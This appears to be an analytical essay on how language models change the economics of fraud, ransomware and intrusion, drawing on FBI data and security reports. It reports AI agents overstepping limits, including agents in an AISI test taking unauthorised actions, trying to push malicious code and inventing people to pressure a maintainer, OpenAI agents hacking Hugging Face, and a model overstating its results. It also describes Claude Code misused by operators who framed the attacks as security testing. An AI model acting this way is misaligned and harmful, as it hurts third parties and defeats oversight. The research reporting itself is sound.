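The longer a scam runs, the more work the scammer has to put into the conversation. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler et al., 2025) reports that scams lasting from minutes to a few days generally take less than $2,000 per victim, while those that build trust over weeks or months can take tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. In one common type, romance baiting, the scammer becomes the victim's friend or romantic partner and then introduces a fake investment platform.

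*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could befriend a scammer's targets. For seven days, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a person with six hours of training, and the other was a system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that sent short messages, made small typing errors and waited before replying. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 complied with the model's request and four with the human's. Participants also trusted the model more than the person.

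The human partners were university staff who fitted the chats around their normal work, whereas real scammers have months of practice. The human and the model also recommended different apps, and installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than sending somebody your savings. The trial is still good evidence that a 2025 model could keep up a friendship for a week without most people realizing it was a model.

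Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% found victims and gained their trust, and senior staff then took over to get the money. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. At least three-quarters reported faked faces or voices, for example in short video calls meant to prove that an invented person was real.

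None of them described a fully automated scam. They said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model to handle all the conversation. This is strong evidence that conversation had not yet become almost free for the people who run these scams.

Tailored fraud against ordinary people may have become profitable since. A scammer who spends fifteen minutes a day on one target for a month works seven and a half hours. That time costs about $17 at the world average wage, though forced workers presumably cost their captors less. Suppose a model sends 1,000 replies in that month and rereads 5,000 tokens of the conversation before each one. At the price OpenAI set for its cheapest model in the summer of 2026, the reading would cost $1, and the writing would add to that. If the cheap model is persuasive enough, criminals have a clear reason to switch to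 it, and they would no longer need a compound that police could raid.

Cheaper conversation would also weaken one of Herley's proposed defences, planting fake victims to waste scammers' time. Spokoyny and colleagues built such a system, mainly to study scams, with language models as the victims. One scammer wrote to one of these fake victims for 28 days. An exchange like that wastes hours of a person's work, but a scammer who used a model would lose perhaps a dollar.

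### More complaints, but not smaller losses

If scammers were pursuing people who had not been worth the effort before, there should be more victims, and the typical victim should lose less. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, allows a rough test. Dividing losses by complaints gives these averages:

| Type of fraud | Complaints, 2023 | Complaints, 2025 | Loss per complaint, 2023 | Loss per complaint, 2024 | Loss per complaint, 2025 |
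|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 39,570 | 72,984 | $115,500 | $137,100 | $118,500 |
| Romance | 17,823 | 23,159 | $36,600 | $37,500 | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 14,190 | 32,424 | $27,800 | $23,400 | $24,600 |
| Employment | 15,443 | 24,688 | $4,500 | $13,200 | $14,700 |
| Extortion | 48,223 | 89,129 | $1,600 | $1,700 | $1,400 |

Complaints rose in all five categories, and complaints about scammers who pose as officials more than doubled. But the average loss fell in only two categories, by about a tenth. In investment fraud, the 33,414 additional complaints came with $4.1 billion more in losses, or about $122,000 each. If those complainants had lost $2,000 each, the average would have dropped to about $64,000. Between 2024 and 2025, investment fraud complaints did rise by half while the average loss fell by 14%, as predicted. But that only returned the average to roughly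 its 2023 level.

Data on older people also match only half of the prediction. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures for 2024 of nearly $4.9 billion in losses and over 147,000 victims aged 60 or more. In 2025 the FBI recorded losses of $7.7 billion and 201,266 complaints from this age group, so the average loss rose from about $33,000 to $38,000.

Complaints are an imperfect measure of victims. Somebody who loses $50 may not tell the FBI, so these figures could miss most of a wave of small frauds. Some people also report attempts in which they lost nothing, which lowers the average loss. Even so, complaints about phishing and spoofing fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, whereas a surge in cheap tailored phishing should have raised them.

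The totals also don't show how much of the growth is due to AI. In 2025 the FBI labelled 22,364 complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. That is about $40,000 per complaint, nearly twice the average of $20,699 for all complaints. The label probably misses many cases, because a victim who took a model for a person has no reason to mention AI. The label also can't show a trend for older people, because the FBI did not track it for them in 2024, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*.

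The simplest interpretation is that scams involving large sums have spread to more people. Models may have helped scammers translate and manage more conversations, but scammers could also have hired or coerced more workers. Small sums may have become worth pursuing too, but these complaints provide little evidence of it.

### Between the click and the money

In many frauds, a click does no harm by itself. The victim still has to enter a password, install something or send money, and other defences can block the fraud at each of these points. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in the seniors' trial had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

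A passkey replaces the password with a secret key that stays on the user's devices or in a password manager. It works only with the real website, so a victim who follows a link to a fake bank has no password to give away. This could make many clicks on phishing links worthless to attackers. Passkeys don't help when victims log in to their real bank and make the payment themselves, as they do in investment and romance scams.

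Banks can refuse or delay suspicious payments, which lowers the chance of payment in Herley's condition. Suppose a bank stops nine out of ten fraudulent payments of $2,000. If a conversation costs $0.20, the scammer now needs one reply in 1,000 to end in an attempted payment to break even, instead of one in 10,000. The scammer is still better off than when conversations cost $20 and no bank intervened, because breaking even then took one in 100. The bank would have to stop 99% of fraudulent payments to cancel out a hundredfold fall in the cost of conversation.

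Checks that rely on the customer's judgement are unlikely to work well. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% did not know they were being scammed. If a bank had asked these customers to confirm a transfer, most would have said yes. Delaying the transfer gives somebody else time to convince them that it is a scam, but after weeks of daily messages, they may trust the scammer more than anyone else.

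## What changes when the attacker needs no human operator?

In the fraud trials, models produced text, and a person then had to act on it. Breaking into a company takes a long series of actions, each depending on the result of the one before. An intruder who has one employee's password must find out what it opens, look for better passwords, move to other machines, recognise the valuable data, and copy or encrypt it. A model that writes a script for one of these steps saves a skilled person some time, but the person still has to carry out the intrusion.

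An AI agent can also do the human operator's work. A program passes the result of each command to the model, which chooses the next one. The model can adjust its next step based on what it finds, such as a password in an old file or a note about where the company keeps its backups. The agent can run without breaks, and an attacker can run as many copies at once as the budget allows.

Worms, malware that spreads from machine to machine by itself, have operated without a human for decades. But a worm can only do what its author programmed in advance. WannaCry, a ransomware worm from 2017, spread through one flaw in Windows and could not look for another way into a patched machine. It also demanded the same few hundred dollars from every victim, because it could not distinguish a hospital's server from a student's laptop.

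### What seventy cents buys

*Ransomware 3.0* is a laboratory prototype from New York University, described in August 2025. As it runs, it gets the code for each stage of an extortion attack from a model. The model surveys the computer, picks out sensitive files, decides whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and writes a ransom note that refers to what it found.

The researchers tested two of OpenAI's freely downloadable models on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. In each run they hid ten sensitive files among a few hundred harmless ones. On average the models recognised six or seven of the ten and carried out the attack on 90 to 96% of the files they chose. The larger model often refused to open private files, but the attack went ahead without that step. The smaller model made encryption mistakes in seven of the eight runs where encryption appeared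 to work, and the researchers note that these can occasionally make files impossible to recover.

In one closely monitored run, the larger model encrypted only the nine files it had recognised as sensitive. Security software designed to detect the rapid encryption of hundreds of documents might miss an attack that small. The researchers suggest planting decoy files and restricting which programs may contact a language model. They didn't build the prototype to evade security software, so we don't know how many commercial products would have caught it.

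A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, or $0.70 at GPT-5's price. However, the researchers assumed that the attacker was already on the victim's machine. They also left out gaining higher privileges, spreading to other machines, negotiating and collecting the money. A criminal has to pay for all of that, and for the attempts that fail:

**cost per payment = (a + r) / (d × p)**

- *a* is the cost of getting into one victim's network.
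- *r* is the cost of carrying out the attack from there.
- *d* is the share of attacks that finish before a defender stops them.
- *p* is the share of those victims who pay.

Suppose access costs $100 per attack, running the model costs $0.70, half of the attacks finish, and one in twenty victims of the finished attacks pays. The criminal then spends about $4,030 for each payment received. Only $28 of that goes to the model, so making the model free would cut the total by less than 1%.

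Replacing a skilled person would greatly reduce the attacker's costs. If an expert spent 20 hours on each intrusion at $50 an hour, the attacker would spend $44,000 for every ransom paid. An agent that could do the whole job for $100 would lower that to $8,000, making it worthwhile to attack a company that would pay a $10,000 ransom. The prototype can't replace the expert, because it never leaves the first machine.

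### Intrusions that agents have carried out

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets, told the model it was helping a security firm test defences, and approved the main escalations, such as the use of an exploit or the choice of data to take. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

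At five minutes of review for every two and a half hours of work, one person could in principle supervise 30 intrusions at once. This was unrealistic because the model often overstated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. The 80 to 90% figure is also Anthropic's own estimate, and it measures effort, so it doesn't capture the importance of choosing whom to attack, which takes little effort but may matter more than anything the model did.

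A year later, criminals and lone activists were working in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026:

- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.
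- A Russian-speaking criminal found one way into AI companies' systems and tried it on about 30 of them in four days, adapting it slightly each time. A worm could have repeated the attack but not adapted it.
- Agents working for a Russian espionage group checked whether security products detected the group's malware, and rebuilt it until they didn't.
- One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions.

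The activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen AI keys, the codes that charge a program's model use to a customer's account. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates also switched to their victims' keys after breaking in. A stolen key lets the attacker run an agent for almost nothing and makes the activity look like the customer's own. It works only until somebody notices, but one lasted roughly three weeks.

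People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data in these operations. Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable and new, so they don't show how common such attacks are. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised agents rather than for their technical skill. Most people on criminal forums had not learned to organise agents by the end of 2025, which may be one reason why Hughes and colleagues saw so little sign of such attacks there.

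The closest case to ransomware without a human operator is a June 2026 attack on a company's database. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), an account written for the security company Sysdig, describes how an agent got in through a known flaw in a tool for building AI applications and moved on to the company's database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. When a login failed, the agent identified the cause and sent a working fix 31 seconds later.

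But the agent handled the extortion badly. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so nobody could have restored the records even if the company had paid. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation. It belongs to a live account, and Clark could not tell whether the attacker controlled it or the model had repeated it from its training data.

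Clark says a language model ran this entire extortion operation, which seems too strong. CyberScoop reports that the agent did not accomplish every step, and Silicon Canals, citing TechCrunch, reports that a person chose the target, set up the servers and supplied credentials.

A ransomware attack on British schools in September 2026 is harder to classify. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, an investigation for Bitdefender, Baciu timed the attacker's commands. After a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, regardless of how much of the command had changed. New tasks took minutes to start. Baciu infers that a person probably chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. But the investigators could not examine the attacker's machine, and someone may have been copying commands from a model by hand.

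The school attacker mostly used tools that come with Windows, and got from one school to others by linking their separate systems of user accounts. This work is tedious, and one wrong detail makes the link fail, but a model can keep correcting its errors. New links are also conspicuous because schools rarely create them, and Baciu notes that an alert for them is easy to set up.

### Tests on practice networks

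The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on simulated networks. One test is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and another is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computation a model used during an attack improved its results by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

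AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in three of ten. On a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI had estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Both models exceeded that trend.

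These results cover only part of an attack. In the simulated networks, the agent starts inside, faces no defenders, and loses nothing by setting off an alarm. Tests with some defences in place are less favourable to attackers. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that agents could alter their attacks to get past some of the protection on individual machines, but their results varied widely from run to run and they left warning signs. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which wrote in March that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

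If an agent sets off alarms, the attacker can lose most of the saving on labour. In the earlier example, the $100 agent cut the cost of each payment from $44,000 to $8,000, because half of its attacks finished. If defenders noticed the agent and stopped nine attacks out of ten, each payment would cost $40,000, almost as much as with the human expert. But the alarms only help companies where somebody responds to them, so a small firm with nobody watching would be no safer.

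### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could ban the accounts described in its reports because the attackers were using its servers. Nobody can ban attackers from using an open-weight model this way, because they can download it, modify it and run it on their own machines. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The open-weight models' built-in safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

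At the developers' prices, an attempt at the corporate attack that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight models. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until about step 11 of the 32 and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, they would have matched it between August and November. AISI cautioned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat such a large jump. By August, *Sovereign by necessity* had concluded that fully automated intrusion into a weakly defended company network was no longer confined to a few closed models.

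### Whether speed breaks the balance

In Healey and Jain's figures, the time from the announcement of a flaw to its first use in attacks fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, estimates minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attackers used the average flaw a week before its patch came out. But a few very early attacks can pull the average below zero even when most patches arrive in time to be useful. If attackers use nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it, the average is also minus seven days.

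Meanwhile, defenders have become slower. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), which covers the telecom company Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days. Organisations had fully patched only 26% of the flaws on the American government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. AI agents don't explain the change. The data end in October 2025, and CPO Magazine notes that organisations had 50% more critical flaws to patch than before.

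On these figures, faster exploits make little difference to a typical company. If it patches after 43 days and attacks begin on day five, it is exposed for 38 days. If attacks begin at once, it is exposed for 43 days, or 13% longer. In 2018, attacks took 63 days to begin, so the same company would have patched in time. Attackers therefore gained most of this advantage before agents could help them.

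Agents can do more harm by attacking more of the exposed companies while the flaw is open. They can also exploit old flaws that never seemed worth a person's time. The database attack in June relied partly on a flaw from 2021. Clark expects agents to make it effectively free to try every old flaw on every neglected system.

Once an attacker is inside, the speed of agents mainly threatens well-defended companies. Kutscher reports that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. A company that takes two weeks to notice an intruder is no worse off if the intruder finishes in three hours instead of three days, but a company that responds within a day is much worse off, because it would have stopped the slower attack. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates got from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.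 The low cost of agents, by contrast, mainly threatens poorly defended companies.

Criminals had already sped up their attacks without agents. Some gangs specialise in breaking in, then hand the access to another gang that carries out the extortion. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first gang now often installs the second gang's tools in advance. Ordinary scripts were enough to eliminate the working day that defenders once had to deal with a minor alert.

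Kutscher did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and attributed the vast majority to basic human and organisational failures. Nobody has published a comparable count for 2026. This year's few dozen cases show that agents can do most of the work in a real intrusion, but that is too few cases to tell whether the total number of intrusions has risen.

### Attackers that weigh no profit

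Some agents have attacked real people and organisations without any criminal directing them. In July 2026 AISI gave agents a simulated network to break into, with internet access and without the developers' safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. In some runs, faulty instructions had led agents to believe that they could not solve the task within the rules, but others overstepped even when they had everything they needed. OpenAI's agents also hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to solve a set of hacking problems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked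 Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they behaved worst when they had a lot of time and computing and a task that might be impossible. The economics of cybercrime doesn't cover these agents. Florêncio and Herley's careless users are safe because criminals drop attacks that don't pay, but an agent that is only trying to finish its task may spend $1,000 of computing on an attack that earns nothing. Making attacks unprofitable does not deter such an agent, so the defender has to block the action itself, as the maintainer did.

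## Is getting paid still the bottleneck?

Criminals need their attacks to produce money they can spend. If collecting that money is the hardest step, cheaper attacks won't add much to their income. Around 2010, researchers found good evidence that it was the hardest step in both selling goods through spam and emptying bank accounts.

### From a spam message to a bank

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the point in the spam business where spammers had the fewest alternatives. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010. Their software visited the websites and grouped pages that looked alike, and from these groups they identified 45 sales operations offering drugs, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. Most were affiliate programs, which run the online shop, take the payments and ship the goods, while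 independent spammers bring in customers for a commission.

To find out which banks handled the money, the researchers attempted 120 orders, using a different prepaid Visa card for each, and 76 payments were authorised. The card issuer could then tell them which bank had accepted each payment on the shop's behalf. The researchers bought only items such as herbal products and software they already had a licence for, and paid no program more than $277.

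One of the emails that researchers traced, sent by a botnet on 27 October, advertised Viagra. The website's domain came from a Russian registrar, its name server was in China and its web server was in Brazil. The payment page ran on a computer in Turkey and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later, the order arrived from Chennai in India.

Spammers could replace most links in this chain cheaply. A new domain could cost less than $1, and a thousand hijacked Western computers cost about $200. But opening an account to accept card payments took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly do business with shops that advertised through spam. The researchers' 76 payments went through only 13 banks. Three of those banks served the shops behind more than 95% of the spam, and one bank in Azerbaijan served the shops behind over 60%.

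These percentages are shares of spam, not of sales, and they cover only the three kinds of goods, which accounted for 38% of the links. The researchers also assumed that all the shops in a program used the same bank, though their orders mostly supported this. Even so, 13 banks is very few compared with the thousands of companies that could host a website.

### What happened after McColo went offline

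If hosting is easy to replace, spam should recover quickly when a host disappears. On 11 November 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian company that rented out servers, after the *Washington Post* showed them what McColo's customers were doing. Those customers included the operators of six major botnets. The PCs in the botnets stayed infected, but nobody could send them orders.

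After McColo was disconnected, Spamhaus saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. The disconnection almost certainly caused the fall, because McColo's botnets started sending again when it briefly got back online through another provider.

Other organisations reported declines of 5% to 90%. Spamhaus suggested that the lowest figures came from places that counted spam only after blocklists had removed most of it. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, similarly found that total spam at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers dropped sharply, but the amount that blocklists caught dropped even more. Mail to non-existent addresses, which the provider could discard immediately, fell from as many as 900,000 messages a day to about 50,000. The botnets had apparently sent much of the spam that was easiest to block, so their disappearance affected people's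 inboxes less than the headlines suggested.

According to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009), spam was back at its old volume by the second half of March, about four months after the disconnection. Spammers recovered faster from later closures, as Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports:

| Host that went offline | Time until spam recovered |
|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | About four months |
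| 3FN, 2009 | Less than a month |
| Real Host, 2009 | Two days |

The later hosts may have mattered less to spammers, which would also make recovery quicker. But Google saw signs that spammers were building sturdier botnets to avoid another shutdown like McColo's. Defenders then went after the botnets themselves, and in early 2010 they shut down or seriously disrupted several large ones. Spam in the first quarter of that year was still 6% higher than a year earlier.

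### What happened when card networks acted

Soon after the study of spammers' banks, Visa and several owners of well-known brands tested its main idea. In June 2011, Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk and raised the fines for banks that broke its rules. Brand owners began placing undercover orders to see which bank took the payment. They then complained to the card network, which could fine the bank or bar it from serving merchants.

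McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 affiliate programs for two years as this happened. They completed 429 purchases and obtained records of about 170 complaints. An account that drew a complaint nearly always stopped taking payments within 30 days. The table shows what happened when the researchers next ordered from a program that had lost an account.

| Next order | Pharmacy, no complaint | Pharmacy, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
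|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Paid through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints forced pharmacies to change banks but did not make them more likely to stop taking cards. Software sellers did much worse. The last column covers only 16 accounts, but the sellers' statements support it. One program told its spammers in November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that the sun was setting on the trade, and a week later reported that every program selling pirated software had closed.

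McCoy and colleagues thought the software campaign worked because it covered every program and targeted each new account as soon as it appeared. A bank had no reason to accept a customer who was certain to bring it another complaint. The campaign against pharmacies was less thorough, and pharmacies were a bigger and more profitable business. Still, one pharmacy spammer complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

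The costs also favoured the defenders. An undercover order cost a few tens of dollars. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A program that lost its account could lose this money too, sometimes more than $1 million.

The surviving pharmacies tried to keep undercover buyers out, which also drove away customers. When one program began asking for photo identification, a spammer who worked for it said only about 10% of orders were going through. Some other programs sold generic drugs under their chemical names to give brand owners less to complain about, and others disguised what they were selling. The share of pharmacy payments with the wrong category code, such as the one for cosmetics, rose from about one in ten in 2010 to roughly seven in ten by the summer of 2012.

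Some sellers who lost their card accounts tried PayPal or Bitcoin, without success. Cards had brought in over 95% of revenue at one large online pharmacy, and few shoppers would learn a new way to pay to buy cheap software. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that cutting off payments could also hold back websites that knock other sites offline for a fee.

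Getting paid was a bottleneck for attackers who sold goods by card, and better writing would not have removed it. If a language model had doubled the number of people who clicked, twice as many customers would have reached a checkout that couldn't take their money.

### More passwords than people to launder the money

Bank password thieves have a similar problem, although they have no shop or customers. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) begins with an American rule that limits a customer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50, and many banks refund the whole loss.

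A bank could not afford to promise refunds for stolen money if a password were enough to move money irreversibly and without a trace. Any customer could transfer their savings to a secret second account, blame a thief, and collect a refund. Banks must therefore be able to reverse most transfers that need only a password, or at least trace who received the money.

Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime, described five thefts from small organisations in which criminals took about $5 million in total. The banks blocked or recovered $4 million of it.

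Thieves get around this with money mules, people who accept stolen money into their own accounts and send it on. Many mules believe they have found a real job working from home. The mule sends the money through a service such as Western Union, in a payment that nobody can reverse. Florêncio and Herley give the example of a thief who transfers $9,000 to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission:

| | Before anyone notices | After the bank reverses the transfer |
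|---|---|---|
| Owner of the hacked account | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

So the thief has really robbed the mule. If the mule can't repay the $8,100, a bank bears the loss.

Banks quickly freeze accounts that receive stolen money, and Krebs found that most mules handled only one transfer. This means that a thief needs roughly one mule for every account. In simplified form:

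**income = min(P, M) × g**

- *P* is the number of accounts for which the thief has a working password.
- *M* is the number of transfers that mules can handle.
- *g* is what the thief keeps from each transfer.

The Torpig botnet was collecting bank passwords at a rate of about 303,000 a year. Cisco estimated in 2010 that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen passwords for every available mule. At that ratio, Torpig's owners would have had mules for 30 accounts a year and, at $8,100 per account, made $243,000. Doubling the number of mules would have doubled their income, while stealing twice as many passwords would have earned them almost nothing extra, apart from a better choice of accounts to empty.

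The prices of stolen passwords support the argument. Florêncio and Herley cite a seller who asked $500 for the passwords to accounts holding $10 million. Nobody who could easily empty those accounts would sell the passwords for that little. Florêncio and Herley caution that such prices come from advertisements, many of which may be fraudulent, and that nobody had published an observation of a completed sale. They also limit their argument to the accounts of American consumers. Small businesses lack the same protection and have more money to steal.

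Recruiting a mule mostly involves persuading someone by email. Language models could make that cheaper, but the cost of the conversation was probably never the main limit on recruitment. If each conversation cost $20 and one in 100 produced a mule, a mule would cost $2,000 and bring in $8,100, so thieves would already have had good reason to recruit as many as they could find. The shortage was more likely of people who had a bank account and would believe the story. Cheaper conversation can't increase their number, though a more convincing story might.

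### When victims send the money themselves

Many of today's largest frauds need no mule to empty the victim's account. In an investment scam, the victim buys cryptocurrency and sends it to the scammer. The victim authorizes the payment, and no bank can reverse it once the cryptocurrency has gone. In Florêncio and Herley's terms, the victim does the mule's job of putting recoverable money beyond the bank's reach.

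The FBI counted $7.2 billion in reported losses from cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, about five-sixths of all losses to investment fraud. Reported losses from account takeovers were $360 million, a twentieth as much. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because someone whose bank refunds a theft has less reason to report it. Still, the gap fits the theory that criminals earn more from payments victims make willingly than from breaking into accounts.

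Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2025, though not all of that money necessarily moved as cryptocurrency. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) puts losses from these complaints at $9.2 billion in 2024. Losses involving cryptocurrency kiosks, which convert cash into cryptocurrency, rose from $246 million to $389 million. A victim who has never used cryptocurrency can take cash to a kiosk and follow instructions over the phone.

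This is a big change from 2012, when sellers of pirated software could not get customers to pay in Bitcoin. A shopper who finds Bitcoin inconvenient can buy from someone else. Someone who believes they are about to become rich, or that a partner needs help, is willing to go to much more trouble. A company that has lost its files to ransomware has a strong reason to learn how to pay.

In fraud where the victim pays willingly, the bottleneck has moved to finding people and winning their trust. That is why scam compounds have needed so many workers, and language models make this work cheaper. The old studies are therefore a good reason to expect that more password theft or pill spam would gain attackers little, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of this kind of fraud.

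Collecting the money is still difficult for some of these criminals. In 2025 the FBI received about 725 complaints of scams in which a courier collects gold or cash from the victim, with losses of $312 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. Software can persuade someone to buy gold, but a person still has to pick it up, and police can arrest that person. Scammers who receive cryptocurrency eventually have to turn it into ordinary money, and an exchange that recognises stolen funds can freeze them. By the end of 2025, criminals on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied had hardly discussed giving this work to AI agents.

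### Reported losses before and after ChatGPT

If language models had removed an important limit on criminals' income, losses should have started to grow faster after 2022. The FBI adds up what people say they have lost when they file a complaint:

| Year | Reported losses | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
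| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses grew by an average of 57% a year in the two years before ChatGPT's release and 27% a year in the three years after. In dollars, the average annual increase went from about $3 billion to $3.5 billion. Neither measure shows a sharp turn when ChatGPT was released.

ChatGPT did not cause losses to more than double between 2020 and 2022. Models could still have had an effect afterward, because growth might have slowed even more without them. Criminals also took time to adopt them, and the series stops before the agent-run intrusions of 2026.

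The loss totals depend on how many people complain. According to CU Times, the FBI received 859,000 complaints in 2024, and the number passed one million in 2025. The average loss per complaint rose by only about 7%, so most of the increase in losses came from the additional complaints. There may have been more crime, or more victims may have known where to report it.

Most victims probably never report their losses. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, that losses in 2025, including unreported ones, were $148 billion. The estimate builds on the FBI's data, and its total and its figures for cryptocurrency and AI-enabled fraud are all about seven times the FBI's. The group seems to have multiplied the FBI's figures by about the same number each time, so the 26%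 rise it reports since 2024 is not independent evidence that losses are growing. If the share of victims who report has changed, both sets of figures will give the wrong trend.

The FBI's count of AI-related complaints can't settle the question either. Those complaints reported $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total for 2025. Total losses rose by $4.3 billion that year, so AI-related losses would explain only about a fifth of the rise even if there had been none in 2024. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the figure a floor and notes that this was the first annual report with a section on AI, so there is no earlier section to compare it with.

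Complaints to the FBI understate the cost of ransomware. The FBI recorded 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with losses of $32 million, or about $9,000 each. That total normally excludes lost business, lost time and the cost of repairs, and some organisations don't report a loss amount. It also excludes attacks that victims report directly to an FBI field office. A single company reporting a $30 million loss would almost double the total, and that increase wouldn't be evidence that ransomware gangs had started using AI.

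Even an accurate total would measure victims' losses, which exceed what criminals keep because mules and couriers take a share and banks and police recover some of the money. The FBI says its operation against cryptocurrency investment scams has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024, about 7% of what people reported losing to such scams in 2025 alone.

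## Can defenders cut their costs as fast?

Recovering stolen money is slow and uncertain, so defenders would rather stop the message that starts the fraud. They can use language models to do this, at the same prices attackers pay. But an attacker pays only for the messages in its own campaign, while a defender has to pay to check everybody's mail, most of which is harmless.

### The price of reading every email

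Heiding and colleagues tested language models on detecting phishing emails as well as writing them. Each check used 287 input tokens and about 300 output tokens. At 2025 prices, checking a thousand emails cost $3.36 with GPT-5 and $8.94 with Claude Opus.

The cheapest models now cost far less. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*), so the same check would cost 18 cents per thousand emails. At the expensive end, Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $4 and $20, which would make the check cost $7.15 per thousand emails.

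The table applies these prices to assumed volumes of 5,000 emails a day for a firm with 50 employees and 10 billion a day for a large provider.

| Cost per year | Small firm | Large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Luna reads every email | $330 | $650 million |
| Carbon reads every email | $13,000 | $26 billion |
| Luna reads 1% of emails | $3 | $6.5 million |
| Carbon reads 1% of emails | $130 | $260 million |

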